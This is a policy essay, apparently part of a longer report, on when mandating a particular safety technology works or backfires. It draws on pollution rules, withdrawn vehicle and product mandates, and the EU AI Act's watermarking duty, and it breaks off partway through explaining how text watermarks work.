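Jaffe and Stavins (1995), summarized in an assessment report by the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, studied a different kind of mandate: building codes for thermal insulation in new American homes from 1979 to 1988. They used differences between states in energy prices, insulation costs and building codes to compare how taxes, subsidies and technical standards affect what builders install. Prices and costs affected what builders installed, but the study detected no effect from building codes. The codes may have varied in ways the data did not capture, or they may have required no more than builders were already doing, and a rule like that does little harm to innovation but also achieves nothing.

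Chlorine manufacturers pass an electric current through salt water in cells. Older cells use mercury or asbestos, and the newer membrane cells use neither. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on Technology Diffusion* (Snyder, Miller and Stavins, 2003) used a hazard model, which estimates how conditions change the chance of an event in a given year, to study when plants switched to membrane cells and when plants still using the older cells closed. It found that regulation reduced demand for chlorine and older plants closed, which left membrane cells with a larger share of the remaining industry. Regulation did not lead existing plants to switch.

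This evidence only partly supports each side of the argument. The cleaner method spread, so the rules did not stop the industry from changing. But a legislator who hoped that existing companies would replace their equipment would have been disappointed, and workers at the closed plants were harmed too.

### Rules that forced innovation

The case for strict rules is that inventors often do nothing until a rule creates customers. In sulfur control, Taylor and colleagues found no more than four relevant American patents in any year before 1970, although the federal government had funded research since the 1950s. After Congress passed national standards in 1970, there were never fewer than 76 a year. They marked the periods in which inventors would have been responding to a new law and found that these periods explained 64 percent of the variation in a carefully selected set of patents from 1975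 onward. In a broader set that went further back, new laws explained 39 percent of the variation and public research spending only 4 percent. Even proposed legislation had an effect, since patents peaked in 1988 while Congress was debating an acid-rain bill that it did not pass.

A review by Hounshell and colleagues reports the same order of events for nitrogen oxides, another pollutant from power plants. In Japan, Germany and the United States, innovation in control technology came only after strict regulation. Strict rules in one country can also help inventors in another. Popp (2004), in *International Innovation and Diffusion of Air Pollution Control Technologies*, found from patent citations that American inventors working on nitrogen oxides built on earlier foreign patents, which suggests they used advances from countries that had adopted strict rules sooner.

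Ashford and colleagues reviewed ten American regulations from the 1970s and early 1980s and classified how industry responded. They separated innovation, the first commercial use of a new idea, from diffusion, the spread of existing technology. They also noted where there was substantial doubt, when the agency proposed the rule, that industry could comply.

| Regulation | Substantial doubt about compliance | Main response |
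|---|---|---|
| Ban on PCBs (insulating fluids in electrical equipment) | Yes | Radically new products |
| Ban on CFCs in aerosol cans | Yes | A new propellant and the pump spray |
| Limit on lead in workplace air | Yes | New smelting and battery-making processes |
| Limits on vinyl chloride, a carcinogen used to make plastic | Yes | Improved processes |
| Limits on lead in gasoline | No | Improved refinery catalysts |
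| Limits on mercury from chlorine plants | No | Improved processes and existing devices |
| Ban on mercury in oil-based paint | No | Existing substitutes |
| Limit on lead in household paint | No | Existing substitutes |
| Limit on cotton dust | No | Existing textile machinery |
| Limit on workplace asbestos | No | Existing hoods and vacuum systems |

All four rules that looked infeasible produced innovation, but only two of the other six did. One of the four, the 1978 rule on workplace lead, set a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air, far below what many plants could achieve with engineering controls. The regulator gave primary smelters ten years to install those controls and secondary smelters and battery makers five, with workers wearing respirators in the meantime. Smelters developed a process that turns lead sulfide into metal in one step, and battery makers learned to cut and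 stretch grids from lead sheet instead of casting them. The asbestos rule, by contrast, was mild enough for companies to meet with equipment they could already buy. Ashford and colleagues argue that a stricter limit would have pushed manufacturers toward substitutes for asbestos.

Newcomers invented many of the new methods. The only American maker of PCBs left the business, and other companies developed the replacement fluids. Firms outside the chemical industry invented the pump spray. A rule that lets only the regulated companies propose a new method would exclude such inventors.

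The ten cases are a small sample, though, and Ashford and colleagues admit that their account is somewhat subjective and impressionistic. They chose cases in which the agency had issued a rule and industry had more or less complied with it, so a rule that industry blocked or could not meet might not appear in the list. California, for example, had to scale back its 1990 requirement for zero-emission vehicles when carmakers could not produce complying cars at a reasonable price.

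The best-known success is the catalytic converter, which cleans a car's exhaust. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90 percent cut in emissions from new cars by 1975 and 1976 but let carmakers choose how to achieve it. Carmakers said they could not meet the standard and obtained extra time. Most chose the converter, starting with the 1975 models. The EPA required oil companies to sell unleaded gasoline from 1974 because lead ruins the converter. Engineers had built a trap that caught lead in the exhaust, and it worked, but not well enough to protect a converter, so it had no market once the whole industry had settled on converters. A standard that leaves the method open can still lead to one dominant device, with fuel pumps and regulations designed around it.

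The Porter hypothesis, named after the business economist Michael Porter, goes further. It holds that strict environmental standards can make companies more competitive if the standards emphasize preventing pollution, leave the choice of technology open and take account of cost. Some of the ten cases fit. Factories that sealed reactors against vinyl chloride leaks also lost less product. The cotton-dust rule sped up the modernization of American textile mills, and Ashford and colleagues think the industry benefited overall. But the machinery had existed since the 1960s, so the rule mainly pushed slow companies to invest in it sooner.

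Statistical tests have given mixed results. Taylor and colleagues cite two of the most prominent. Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found no correlation between industries' patents and their spending on pollution control, which they used as a measure of how strict the rules were. Lanjouw and Mody (1996) found that spending and patents moved together, with patents about two years behind. Both studies used broad totals, which don't show what happened to any one technology. They also test only whether strict rules lead to invention, not whether the inventions repay what the rules cost, which is much harder to show.

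### Europe's 2024 revision

The European system has been better at spreading the best current techniques than at encouraging new ones. The Commission aims to revise each reference document about every eight years, and a technique cannot affect the binding levels until plants have used it at scale. The revised directive, which took effect in August 2024, tries to encourage emerging techniques and set up an innovation center in Seville to collect and assess them. Authorities may now exempt a plant from the normal requirements for up to 30 months, up from nine, while it tests an emerging technique. A plant that adopts an emerging technique with better results than the current best may have six years to reach the new level instead of the usual four. A plant that is rebuilt for deep decarbonization may have eight years.

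The revision also requires authorities to set the strictest limits that each plant can achieve within the binding range. That could strengthen the ratchet, because a plant that shows it can do better gives the authority grounds to demand it. The extra time makes trying a new method less risky, but in the $70 example a company would still earn nothing for the units beyond the limit.

Member states had until July 2026 to write the revision into national law, and the levels for emerging techniques will appear in permits only as the Commission adopts new conclusions for each sector. It is too early to measure any effect on innovation.

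### What separates the two groups of cases

How far a rule goes beyond existing practice seems to matter most. A building code that requires what builders already do changes nothing. The 1979 scrubber rule required what good equipment could already achieve, so it spread that equipment and gave inventors a reason to make it cheaper. The workplace lead rule required something many plants could not yet do. In the $70 example, this is like lowering the limit from 10 units to 5. The old device becomes illegal, and the inventor of the new one can sell it to every plant. But nobody then gains by getting from 3 units to 1, so a strict limit spurs innovation only until companies comply, unless the regulator tightens it again. Ashford and colleagues disagree with Popp less than they appear to, because they asked whether a rule brought any innovation at all, while Popp asked whether inventors kept improving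 the result.

It also matters whether the law prescribes a method or a result, and the scrubber data allow a rough comparison. The average removal rate of new scrubbers rose under the 1971 rule, which utilities could meet in several ways. It leveled off under the 1979 rule, which left them little choice, and rose again after 1990. But scrubbers were a young technology in the 1970s, and young technologies are easier to improve, so the choice of methods may explain only part of the early rise. Ashford and colleagues think, more generally, that detailed specifications may discourage innovation while spreading the best current technology quickly. Where most companies lag behind the best, that trade-off may be worthwhile.

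Companies need time to meet a demanding limit. The smelters had ten years, and carmakers had about five and then obtained more. If the deadline comes too early, companies buy existing technology or press the legislature for a delay, as happened under the Clean Water Act. The Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act both contain waivers for companies that try something new, but these did little to encourage innovation in the period Ashford and colleagues studied.

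Certainty about a rule can either encourage or discourage innovation. Inventors need to believe that the rule will come and will last. During the 1980s they expected Congress to require cheap, moderately effective scrubbers at old power plants, and the EPA directed its research toward them. The 1990 law let utilities switch to different coal instead, and the market that inventors had prepared for never appeared. But Ashford and colleagues warn that a company that knows exactly what the law will require has no reason to do more than the minimum. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018), a literature review from an American technology-policy institute, finds conditions that make innovation more likely but none that guarantee it.

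If most companies fall well short of a good existing method, requiring it will probably do more good than harm for some years. If most already use it, or if a promising rival is close to market, the mandate mainly protects the old method. A drafter should also work out what a company would earn by doing better than the clause requires. If it would earn nothing, the drafter should expect cheaper versions of the named technique rather than better ones.

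The same reasoning applies to a mandate for an AI safety technique, including the danger that suppliers of the named technique will defend it. The most effective remedies from pollution law are harder to copy, because a charge or a strict limit depends on measuring emissions at the chimney, and most AI harms have no equivalent measurement. A scrubber may run for thirty years, while developers replace their models within months. An AI company will therefore rarely be stuck with old equipment, but the clause that names a technique may be out of date before the first inspection.

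## Checking the proposal against safety technologies that were required and then withdrawn

The scrubber rules may have held back better scrubbers, but the scrubbers they required did remove sulfur dioxide. Other mandates required devices that drivers disabled, that broke down in service or that killed people they were supposed to protect. Legislators, courts or agencies later withdrew or rewrote those mandates. In several cases, someone had evidence of the problem before the rule took effect.

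### The seat-belt interlock

Few Americans wore seat belts in the early 1970s, so the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal vehicle safety standards, tried to make them do so. From August 1973, it required an ignition interlock in new cars without automatic protection such as airbags, which meant nearly all new cars. The interlock kept the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had buckled their belts.

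The agency knew that belts worked, but not how drivers would react to the interlock. The device was introduced quickly and without extensive field trials, according to a summary of a Transportation Research Board account in Automobile and American Life (2026), a motoring history blog. Many motorists disconnected it or found a way around it. In March 1974 a member of Congress asked the agency about a device offered for sale to defeat the interlock, and the agency's chief counsel replied by letter (Schneider, 1974, *FMVSS Interpretation*). In another agency letter, Dyson (1974, *FMVSS Interpretation*) explained that the standard applied only to new vehicles, so it did little to stop owners from disabling the interlock at home.

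The interlock probably raised belt use. What appears to be an agency letter, copied into a forum thread called *doing some research seatbelt interlock*, estimated that at most 60 percent of people in 1974 models wore their lap and shoulder belts properly. The letter predicted that this share would fall as more drivers learned to disable the system. In 1984, ten years after the interlock was withdrawn, only 12.5 percent of occupants wore belts, according to NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, a proposal from the 1990s. The comparison is rough because buyers of new cars may differ from other drivers.

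The first sign of the failure was public anger, which members of both houses of Congress repeated in floor speeches. President Gerald Ford signed the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974* on 27 October 1974, about fourteen months after the first cars with interlocks left the factory. NHTSA deleted the interlock requirement within days.

Congress repealed the rule and restricted future ones. The U.S. Code (2009) prohibited any safety standard from requiring an interlock, or even allowing one as a way to comply, and limited warning buzzers to eight seconds. Two petitioners later asked NHTSA to require technology that encourages belt use, and asked again after it replied that it lacked the legal authority. In a rule on airbags, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection* (2000), NHTSA repeated that the 1974 law still prevented it from doing so, although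 it acknowledged that belt-wearing habits had changed considerably. Congress relaxed the ban in 2012, but the current text of the U.S. Code's *Nonuse of safety belts* still prohibits any standard from requiring an interlock. A columnist at The Detroit Bureau calls the interlock a good idea whose time had not come. If he is right, the agency lost the chance to try again later because it introduced the interlock too early. This matters for the more recent American mandate for technology that stops drunk people from driving.

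### Antilock brakes on trucks

When a truck's wheels lock, it slides, and a tractor-trailer may jackknife. Standard 121, which took effect in 1975, required trucks with air brakes to stop from 60 miles an hour within a set distance, without locking any wheel for more than a moment. The standard did not name a device, but in *Paccar, Inc. v. National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (1978), the Ninth Circuit concluded that in practice a manufacturer could comply only with an antilock system, a small computer at each axle that releases the brake briefly when a wheel begins to lock.

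NHTSA thought manufacturers could readily meet the standard because some cars and aircraft already had antilock brakes and some trucks could easily stop in the required distance. It relied on manufacturers' statements that the systems were reliable and on the absence of reported accidents. Before the standard took effect, the agency's only reliability testing of trucks with the new components was a study that left out stops at higher speeds. Afterward it tested three tractor-trailers.

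The trouble began when the devices were mass-produced. Consolidated Freightways, a trucking company, checked some of its new trailers and found that 65 percent of the antilock devices were malfunctioning. A second check in March 1976 found 48 percent. General Motors had reported a failure rate of 59 percent in a letter dated April 1974, nearly a year before the standard applied to trucks. These samples were small, but in each of them about half or more of the devices did not work. Radio interference could make the brakes fail without warning. Some drivers and fleet managers disconnected warning lights that flashed constantly, and Greyhound, the bus company, disconnected the antilock system when its new buses arrived.

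A truck with a broken antilock system could also be more dangerous than an older truck without one. The required stopping distance was so short that manufacturers had fitted much stronger front brakes. When the electronics failed, those brakes could lock the wheels or pull the truck to one side.

The agency learned of these failures slowly. Manufacturers had to report safety defects by law, but truck owners did not always tell them about the defects. Much of the evidence came from fleets that inspected their own vehicles and from a public hearing in October 1975. NHTSA lengthened the permitted stopping distance in steps, from 217 feet in the original proposal to 293 feet in 1976, and suspended the standard for buses. The Ninth Circuit struck down the stopping-distance requirement in April 1978, because unforeseen problems with the new brakes had made the standard unreasonable and impracticable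 when it took effect. The judges agreed that trucks needed better brakes and that a perfected antilock system would help, but they required evidence that the systems were reliable and safe in use before the agency could impose them again. The rest of the standard remained in force, according to an agency letter (Levin 1978, in *FMVSS Interpretation*).

American suppliers then largely abandoned the technology. NHTSA's *Stability and Control of Medium and Heavy Vehicles During Braking* (1995), the rule that eventually restored the requirement, reports that one manufacturer's output fell from about 180,000 units a year before the ruling to about 500 in 1984. Development continued in Europe, where fleets reported one or two component failures per 1,000 vehicles a month. From 1989 to 1991 NHTSA ran its own trial of 200 trucks in ordinary service. It had predicted 4 to 20 malfunctions based on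 the European data, and it counted 19 failed components. In its track tests, every stop with antilock brakes was stable. The brakes shortened stopping distances by up to 47 percent for a tractor without a trailer, but by only 4 percent in one test of a fully loaded truck.

The new requirement applied to tractors from March 1997 and to other heavy vehicles over the next two years. It differed from Standard 121 in ways that a drafter can copy. It did not force manufacturers to fit stronger brakes, so a failure would be less dangerous. Trucks that tow trailers needed a second warning lamp in the cab for faults in the trailer's antilock system. The rule also explicitly required antilock brakes. NHTSA explained that a pure performance standard would need costly tests at many speeds and loads and on many road surfaces, and that the results would vary too much. But the rule defined antilock brakes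 by their function, so any system qualifies if it senses wheel slip and adjusts the brakes in response. Tractors also had to pass a test of braking in a curve on a slippery surface. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards*, NHTSA later denied a petition from a man who claimed that antilock brakes on tractor-trailers increased fatal crashes.

### Airbags and the average man

From 1971 on, the US auto safety regulator, NHTSA, issued several rules requiring crash protection that works without any action by the occupant, such as airbags or automatic seat belts. In 1981 it cancelled the latest of these rules because carmakers planned to comply with automatic belts that owners could detach, which the agency expected to save few lives. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that NHTSA had not justified the cancellation. Even if detachable belts were ineffective, it said, the agency should have considered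 disallowing them or requiring airbags. A new rule in 1984 again let carmakers choose the method, but in 1991 Congress required airbags in all new cars by the 1998 model year and in light trucks a year later.

To comply, a car had to protect both belted and unbelted dummies in a crash into a rigid barrier at 30 miles an hour. These tests used only dummies representing an average-size adult man (Federal Register, 1998). Stopping an unbelted man at that speed takes an airbag that fills quickly and firmly, and such a bag can kill someone who is very close to it when it inflates.

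NHTSA knew about the danger, which carmakers had raised at the agency's first public meeting on automatic restraints in 1969. Carmakers also reported good results in the 1970s from bags that could inflate at two levels of force. In its 1984 analysis, the agency accepted that the bag could be more dangerous than the crash for a small number of children. It compared the airbag to a drug with great benefits and limited side effects, and concluded that the benefits far outweighed the harm.

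By November 1996 airbags had saved an estimated 1,664 people and killed at least 52, including 32 children. Passenger airbags accounted for 164 of the people saved and 33 of those killed. Nine of the children were infants in rear-facing seats next to the airbag. Most of the other children wore no belt and slid forward when the driver braked. Ten of the 19 drivers killed were women no taller than 5 feet 2 inches. Most of the crashes were at low speed. NHTSA projected that airbags would kill 128 children a year if every car had the same bags and nothing else changed.

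Investigators examined individual crashes and counted one child killed by an airbag in 1993, five in 1994, eight in 1995 and 18 in the first eleven months of 1996, as the number of cars with passenger airbags rose from about two million to 27 million. The field trial of 500,000 cars that the government planned in 1977 but never completed would probably not have exposed the problem. In the first 27 months that 1996 and 1997 models were on the road, airbags killed 1.43 people per million registered vehicles, so half a million cars would have produced about one death. A crash test with a child dummy close to the bag would have been a much better way to find the problem.

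Carmakers blamed the test, which they said dictated how powerful the inflator had to be. NHTSA's later data only partly support them, because some companies had already reduced the power of their bags or moved them farther from the driver while the old test was still in force. But companies gained nothing under the test by protecting a child. The test was also designed for a time when people rarely wore belts, and by 1996 about 68 percent did.

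In March 1997 NHTSA allowed carmakers to use a gentler test so that they could quickly fit less powerful bags. The 2000 rule required tests with dummies representing an infant, a three-year-old, a six-year-old and a small woman. Carmakers could comply by switching the bag off when a child was in the seat or by designing it to inflate more gently. The rate of deaths caused by airbags in 1998 models was 66 percent lower than in the two previous model years. Redesign accounts for only part of this drop, because parents were also moving children to the back seat. In cars with passenger airbags, the share of infants and toddlers riding in the back rose from about 70 percent in 1995 to about 90 percent in 1999.

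Weaker airbags may protect large unbelted adults less well. NHTSA could not settle on a speed for the crash test with unbelted dummies, so it provisionally chose the lower of two and planned to collect data for several years. The redesign rule came seven years after the first recorded child death, and it kept the airbag requirement.

### Utah's digital signatures

Utah's Digital Signature Act of 1995, reenacted in revised form in 1996, gave legal force to signatures made with one technique, public-key cryptography, but did not force anyone to buy anything. The signer uses a secret key to produce the signature, and anyone can check it with a matching public key. Organizations called certification authorities, which the state licensed, vouch for whose key it is. FindLaw's *Public Key Infrastructures and "Digital Signature" Legislation* notes that much of the later legislation followed the same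 licensing approach.

The cryptography was sound, but there was no evidence that people would want the system. Government Technology quoted a supporter named Danielson, who expected the private sector to build it, with national banks issuing expensive keys for large transactions and a corner body shop selling keys good for $250. The law also required a state agency to act as a certification authority, until the Utah Legislature's *Amendments to Digital Signature Act* (2000) made this optional.

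In 2000 Congress barred denying a signature legal effect just because it was electronic, whatever technology produced it, and Utah adopted a similar law. A typed name or a click could be enough, without keys, certificates or licenses. In Windley's *Erasing the Digital Signature Law* (2005), a blog post by a technologist, the case for repealing Utah's digital signature law was simply that nobody was using it. The National Notary Association's *UT Senate Bill 20* (2006) records that the governor signed the repeal on 10 March 2006, eleven years after the original act.

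### Write-once records

American brokers must keep records of their business so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. In 1997 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed them to keep these records electronically, but only in a format that nobody could rewrite or erase, which at the time typically meant optical disks. The SEC had good reason to expect this to work, because a disk that physically can't be rewritten protects what is on it.

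Companies then moved to databases and shared servers, which update records constantly, so the write-once rule did not fit them. In 2003 the SEC accepted ordinary hard disks if built-in controls prevented anyone from overwriting a record during the period it had to be kept. Many firms still ran a separate write-once archive purely to satisfy the rule, while their staff worked from another system. In December 2016 the brokers' self-regulatory body fined 12 firms a total of $14.4 million for failing to keep records in the required format, and the following year trade associations petitioned for a change to the rule.

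In October 2022 the SEC added an alternative to write-once storage. Firms may keep using it or switch to a system that logs every change and deletion, with the time and the person responsible, so that an investigator can recreate the original record. The change took 25 years, although the SEC could have stated the rule's purpose from the start as being able to recover the original. Security rules on passwords and cryptographic modules have had similar trouble keeping up with technology.

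### New Jersey's smart guns

A smart gun, which New Jersey law calls a personalized handgun, is designed to fire only for an authorized user, to prevent children from shooting themselves and thieves from using stolen guns. In 2002, when no dealer sold one, New Jersey passed a law that would be triggered when personalized handguns went on sale anywhere in the United States. Three years after the state's attorney general confirmed that they were available, New Jersey dealers would be allowed to sell almost no other kind of handgun.

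The legislature had no field evidence because no product existed yet. It expected the guaranteed market to attract inventors, as strict pollution limits had done. But the law gave gun owners who opposed the mandate a reason to stop the first smart gun from being sold, even in other states. In 2014 dealers in California and Maryland planned to sell the Armatix iP1, a pistol that a special wristwatch unlocks. Both backed down after protests, and the Maryland dealer received death threats. Later that year New Jersey's attorney general found that the iP1 did not meet the legal definition, because anyone could fire it while the watch was within about ten inches. In 2017 a hacker showed that cheap magnets could make it fire without the watch.

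Supporters of New Jersey's smart gun mandate, including its original sponsor, came to regard it as an obstacle to smart guns. In July 2019, after nearly 17 years in which the mandate never took effect, the state replaced it with a requirement that each dealer stock at least one approved smart gun once a state commission has approved a model.

It is hard to tell how much the law delayed the technology. Gun owners had already boycotted Smith & Wesson in 2000 after the company promised the federal government it would develop smart guns. The iP1 was also expensive and unreliable. But the 2014 protesters cited New Jersey's law, which made a product they could have ignored a threat to every handgun buyer in the state.

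### The sleepwear that passed the test

A standard that leaves the method open can fail too. In 1971 the federal government issued a flammability standard for young children's sleepwear. A strip of fabric had to resist a small flame held to its edge for three seconds, even after 50 washes. The standard named no chemical, and manufacturers could use any fabric that passed.

Many manufacturers treated the polyester in children's sleepwear with a flame retardant known as Tris. The treated fabric passed the flame test, and nobody had to test whether it was safe for a child to wear every night. In January 1977 the chemists Arlene Blum and Bruce Ames reported in *Science* that Tris caused mutations in bacteria. The National Cancer Institute found in feeding tests that it caused tumors in rats and mice. The Consumer Product Safety Commission banned Tris in children's clothing that April, about six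 years after the flammability standard was issued. A court overturned the ban on procedural grounds, but manufacturers had already stopped using the chemical. Some switched to a related chemical, chlorinated Tris, and dropped that too after it caused mutations in laboratory tests.

The flammability standard stayed in force, and in 1996 the commission exempted tight-fitting sleepwear, which burns less readily because there is less air between cloth and skin. A rule that named an approved treatment might have avoided the flame retardant Tris if the regulator had checked the chemical first. Leaving the method open therefore only shifts responsibility for side effects from the regulator to the companies, unless the rule also requires companies to test for them.

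### When each requirement began and ended

| Requirement | Began | Changed or ended | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | 1973 | 1974, Congress prohibited it | Drivers resented it and disabled it |
| Antilock brakes on trucks | 1975 | 1978, a court struck it down; required again from 1997 | Devices failed in service and left strong brakes uncontrolled |
| Airbags | 1984 (one option), 1991 (by statute) | 1997 and 2000, redesign | Tests used only an average-size man |
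| Utah's digital signatures | 1995 | 2006, repeal | Few people used the system |
| Write-once records | 1997 | 2022, alternative added | Storage technology changed |
| New Jersey's smart guns | 2002, never took effect | 2019, replaced | Opponents had a reason to block the first product |
| Children's sleepwear | 1971 | 1977, Tris banned; flame test kept | The test ignored the chemical's toxicity |

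### Five warning signs

A drafter can look for these signs before a mandate becomes law.

1. Users can defeat the technique and have a reason to. The interlock inconvenienced drivers on every trip, and any of them could have it disconnected. A drafter should ask who puts up with the inconvenience and who could switch the technique off.
2. It fails in field conditions, or nobody has tried it there. Test-track results and experience with other products are not enough. The useful figure is how many units still work after a year or two with ordinary owners. A trial of 200 trucks was enough to answer that for antilock brakes.
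3. Developers tested it on the wrong population. The people at greatest risk may differ from those in the tests, as children did from the average-size male dummy. People's behavior may also change after the test is written.
4. It has side effects that the required test does not measure. Rare ones may escape even a large trial, so someone independent of the seller should work out how the technique could cause harm and test for that directly. It also matters what happens when the technique breaks, since a failed device can be worse than none.
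5. It gives someone an interest against improvement. That could be a supplier who would lose its market, as with scrubbers, or opponents who can avoid the mandate by keeping a qualifying product off the shelves.

The fourth sign should carry the most weight because a mandate exposes everyone to the side effect. The first is less serious because a mandate can survive it if enough people comply anyway. Safety belts, for example, depend on people choosing to wear them.

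Utah's law and the SEC's rule would have shown few of these warning signs. The cryptography and the write-once disks did what their designers claimed, but both texts specified one technology when the legislature and the SEC wanted a result that other technologies could also deliver. A promise to update such a text later is weak protection. The Department of Transportation's *Truck and Trailer Brake Standards* (1974), a paper written for President Ford in the days around the start of the truck-brake rule, included a plan to announce that the department would modify the rule if a manufacturer found a cheaper way to meet it. Manufacturers could not have enforced that statement of intent.

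### The mandates that worked

Legislators can't judge how often mandates fail from a list of withdrawn ones. People remember failures because they lead to lawsuits, repeals and angry hearings, while techniques that work become ordinary equipment. The list also leaves out useless mandates that nobody bothers to repeal, such as the building codes that made no detectable difference to insulation.

Car safety has a better record than these cases suggest. In *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, NHTSA researcher Kahane (2015) estimated that the main technologies associated with federal standards saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012, with seat belts accounting for more than half (The Regulatory Review, *Safety Standards Make an Impact*, 2015). Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA* lists 79,989 lives saved by energy-absorbing steering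 columns and almost 6,200 by electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to prevent a skid and has been standard in new vehicles since the 2012 model year.

These are the regulator's own estimates, and some of the benefit would have come without a mandate because carmakers introduced several of the technologies voluntarily. But the method is reasonable. Kahane compares crash deaths in vehicles of the same model built just before and just after it got the technology, and repeats the analysis on later vehicles where possible. For seat belts, frontal airbags and stability control, the measured effect stayed fairly stable. Stability control had been on sale for years before NHTSA required it, so the agency could study its effect on real crashes before writing the mandate, using data that the interlock's designers did not have.

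Airbags and truck brakes count as successes as well as failures. By 1 April 2000, investigators had confirmed that airbags had killed 158 people, 92 of them children, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that they had saved 5,303. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2014 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2015) estimates that frontal airbags saved 2,396 people aged 13 and over in 2014, when many cars had redesigned bags, and that seat belts saved 12,802. If Congress had responded to the child deaths by prohibiting any standard that required or allowed airbags, as it did with the seat belt interlock, it would have given up most of the airbag's benefit to remove a danger that engineers could greatly reduce.

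## Judging a watermarking requirement

Since 2 August 2026, a company that offers a new chatbot or image generator in the European Union has had to mark the system's output so that software can recognize it as artificial. The mark can reduce deception only if the developer applies it, the mark survives until someone sees the content, a detector finds it, and a person understands the result.

### The European duty

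Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to ensure that the outputs carry a machine-readable mark and are detectable as artificially generated or manipulated. The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible", given the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The article sets no numerical threshold for any of these four qualities. A separate paragraph requires organizations that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial.

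The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026, which also delayed the high-risk duties, gave companies with systems already on the market extra time, until 2 December 2026, to adapt without disrupting the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to *Commission confirms Transparency Code of Practice as adequate*, a note by the law firm Faegre Drinker.

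According to Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update*, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) exclude short outputs such as captions, source code, AI-generated translations, and standard editing that leaves the meaning unchanged from the marking duty. Much machine-written text can therefore lawfully circulate without a mark.

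### What the code of practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, drafted by independent experts and published in June 2026, gives the technical detail. It states that in most cases no single marking technique can meet all four requirements. Signatories therefore mark images, audio, video, and text in files such as PDFs with both a digitally signed record in the file's metadata and a watermark that people cannot perceive.

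There are exceptions. Plain text, such as a chatbot's reply, needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. Text shorter than 200 tokens (words or pieces of words) needs no watermark because current methods are unreliable at that length. One layer is also enough for a mainly instructional product whose output cannot leave a closed environment.

The code makes other measures optional. A company may keep a log of its outputs, or store fingerprints, which are condensed descriptions that allow a later match, but neither is sufficient alone. It may also offer forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation in unmarked content, but the drafters did not consider this mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

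The drafters were less cautious about text watermarks. The code states that these may be less reliable for free-form text, and it lets companies restrict the detector to verified experts, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, because its results may be misleading. A technique whose results are too uncertain to show the public is a weak candidate for a mandate. The drafters probably had little choice, since Article 50(2) expressly covers text and they had no better technique to offer.

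The code doesn't set a maximum error rate either. Companies must show "low" error rates on varied samples and test whether marks withstand ordinary processing and malicious tampering. The code has no numerical measure of effectiveness. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that there are no widely accepted benchmarks yet, so providers will rely on their own tests at first. An inspector can easily see that a company has a watermark, but has no agreed way to tell whether it is good enough.

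Other parts of the code leave room for better methods. A signatory may use a different technique, or only one, if it proves to the authorities that the alternative performs at least as well on all four requirements. Until recognized benchmarks exist, it can rely on documented internal tests, which the authorities may review. A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one works at least as well and still recognizes older marks. The code will be reviewed at least every two years, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

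Interoperability is the least developed requirement. Without it, a fact-checker checking an unlabelled image would have to try each developer's detector in turn. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt a common way of sending queries to each other's detectors, a public signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, a shared detector, or something comparable.

According to the amending regulation's preamble, the code gives no presumption of conformity. But the European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have judged the code adequate, and the Commission says signatories can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Other companies must prove their own measures are adequate, and national authorities will assess each case. About 190 organizations had signed by the end of July 2026.

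The code names no product, but IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, concludes that only the standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) meets the code's criteria for signed metadata. The American truck-brake standard of 1975 likewise described a result that manufacturers could in practice reach with only one kind of device.

### China, California and India

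Three other jurisdictions have marking rules that differ in the media they cover and in what they require of platforms that show the content.

| Rule | Start | Media | Required mark | Platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems | Text, images, audio, video | Machine-readable mark | No duty under this paragraph |
| China's labelling measures and standard GB 45438-2025 | 1 September 2025 | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Perceptible label in many cases, plus a record in the metadata | Must check files for the record and label the content |
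| California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), as amended in 2025 | 2 August 2026 | Images, audio, video | Hidden disclosure, plus a visible one that users can choose | Large platforms must show origin data from 2027 |
| India's amended rules for online intermediaries | 20 February 2026 | Images, audio, video | Prominent label, plus permanent metadata or an identifier where feasible | Large platforms must ask uploaders to declare synthetic content, and check |

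China's rules are the most detailed. The metadata must include the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. The standard also requires the lettering of a visible label on an image to be at least 5 percent as high as the length of the image's shortest side. The measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. India's October 2025 draft would have required visible labels to cover at least 10 percent of an image, but the final rules dropped that minimum.

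California's act applies to generative systems with more than a million monthly users. The hidden disclosure it requires must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. Providers must also offer a free detection tool. The act leaves out text, the medium in which marking works least well.

The European code encourages, but does not require, signatories that run platforms to preserve metadata. A European developer can therefore comply fully even if viewers never learn that an image is AI-generated.

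### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a random number determines which one it writes. A watermark changes that last step. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes a method that is easy to follow if we treat each token as a word.

1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding word and uses the result to divide the vocabulary. In this example, a quarter of the words are favored and the rest are not.
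2. It slightly raises the probability of the favored words, and the model then chooses as usual. If only one word makes sense, the model will almost always still choose it.
3. For the next word the software makes a new division, so no particular word is favored throughout the text.
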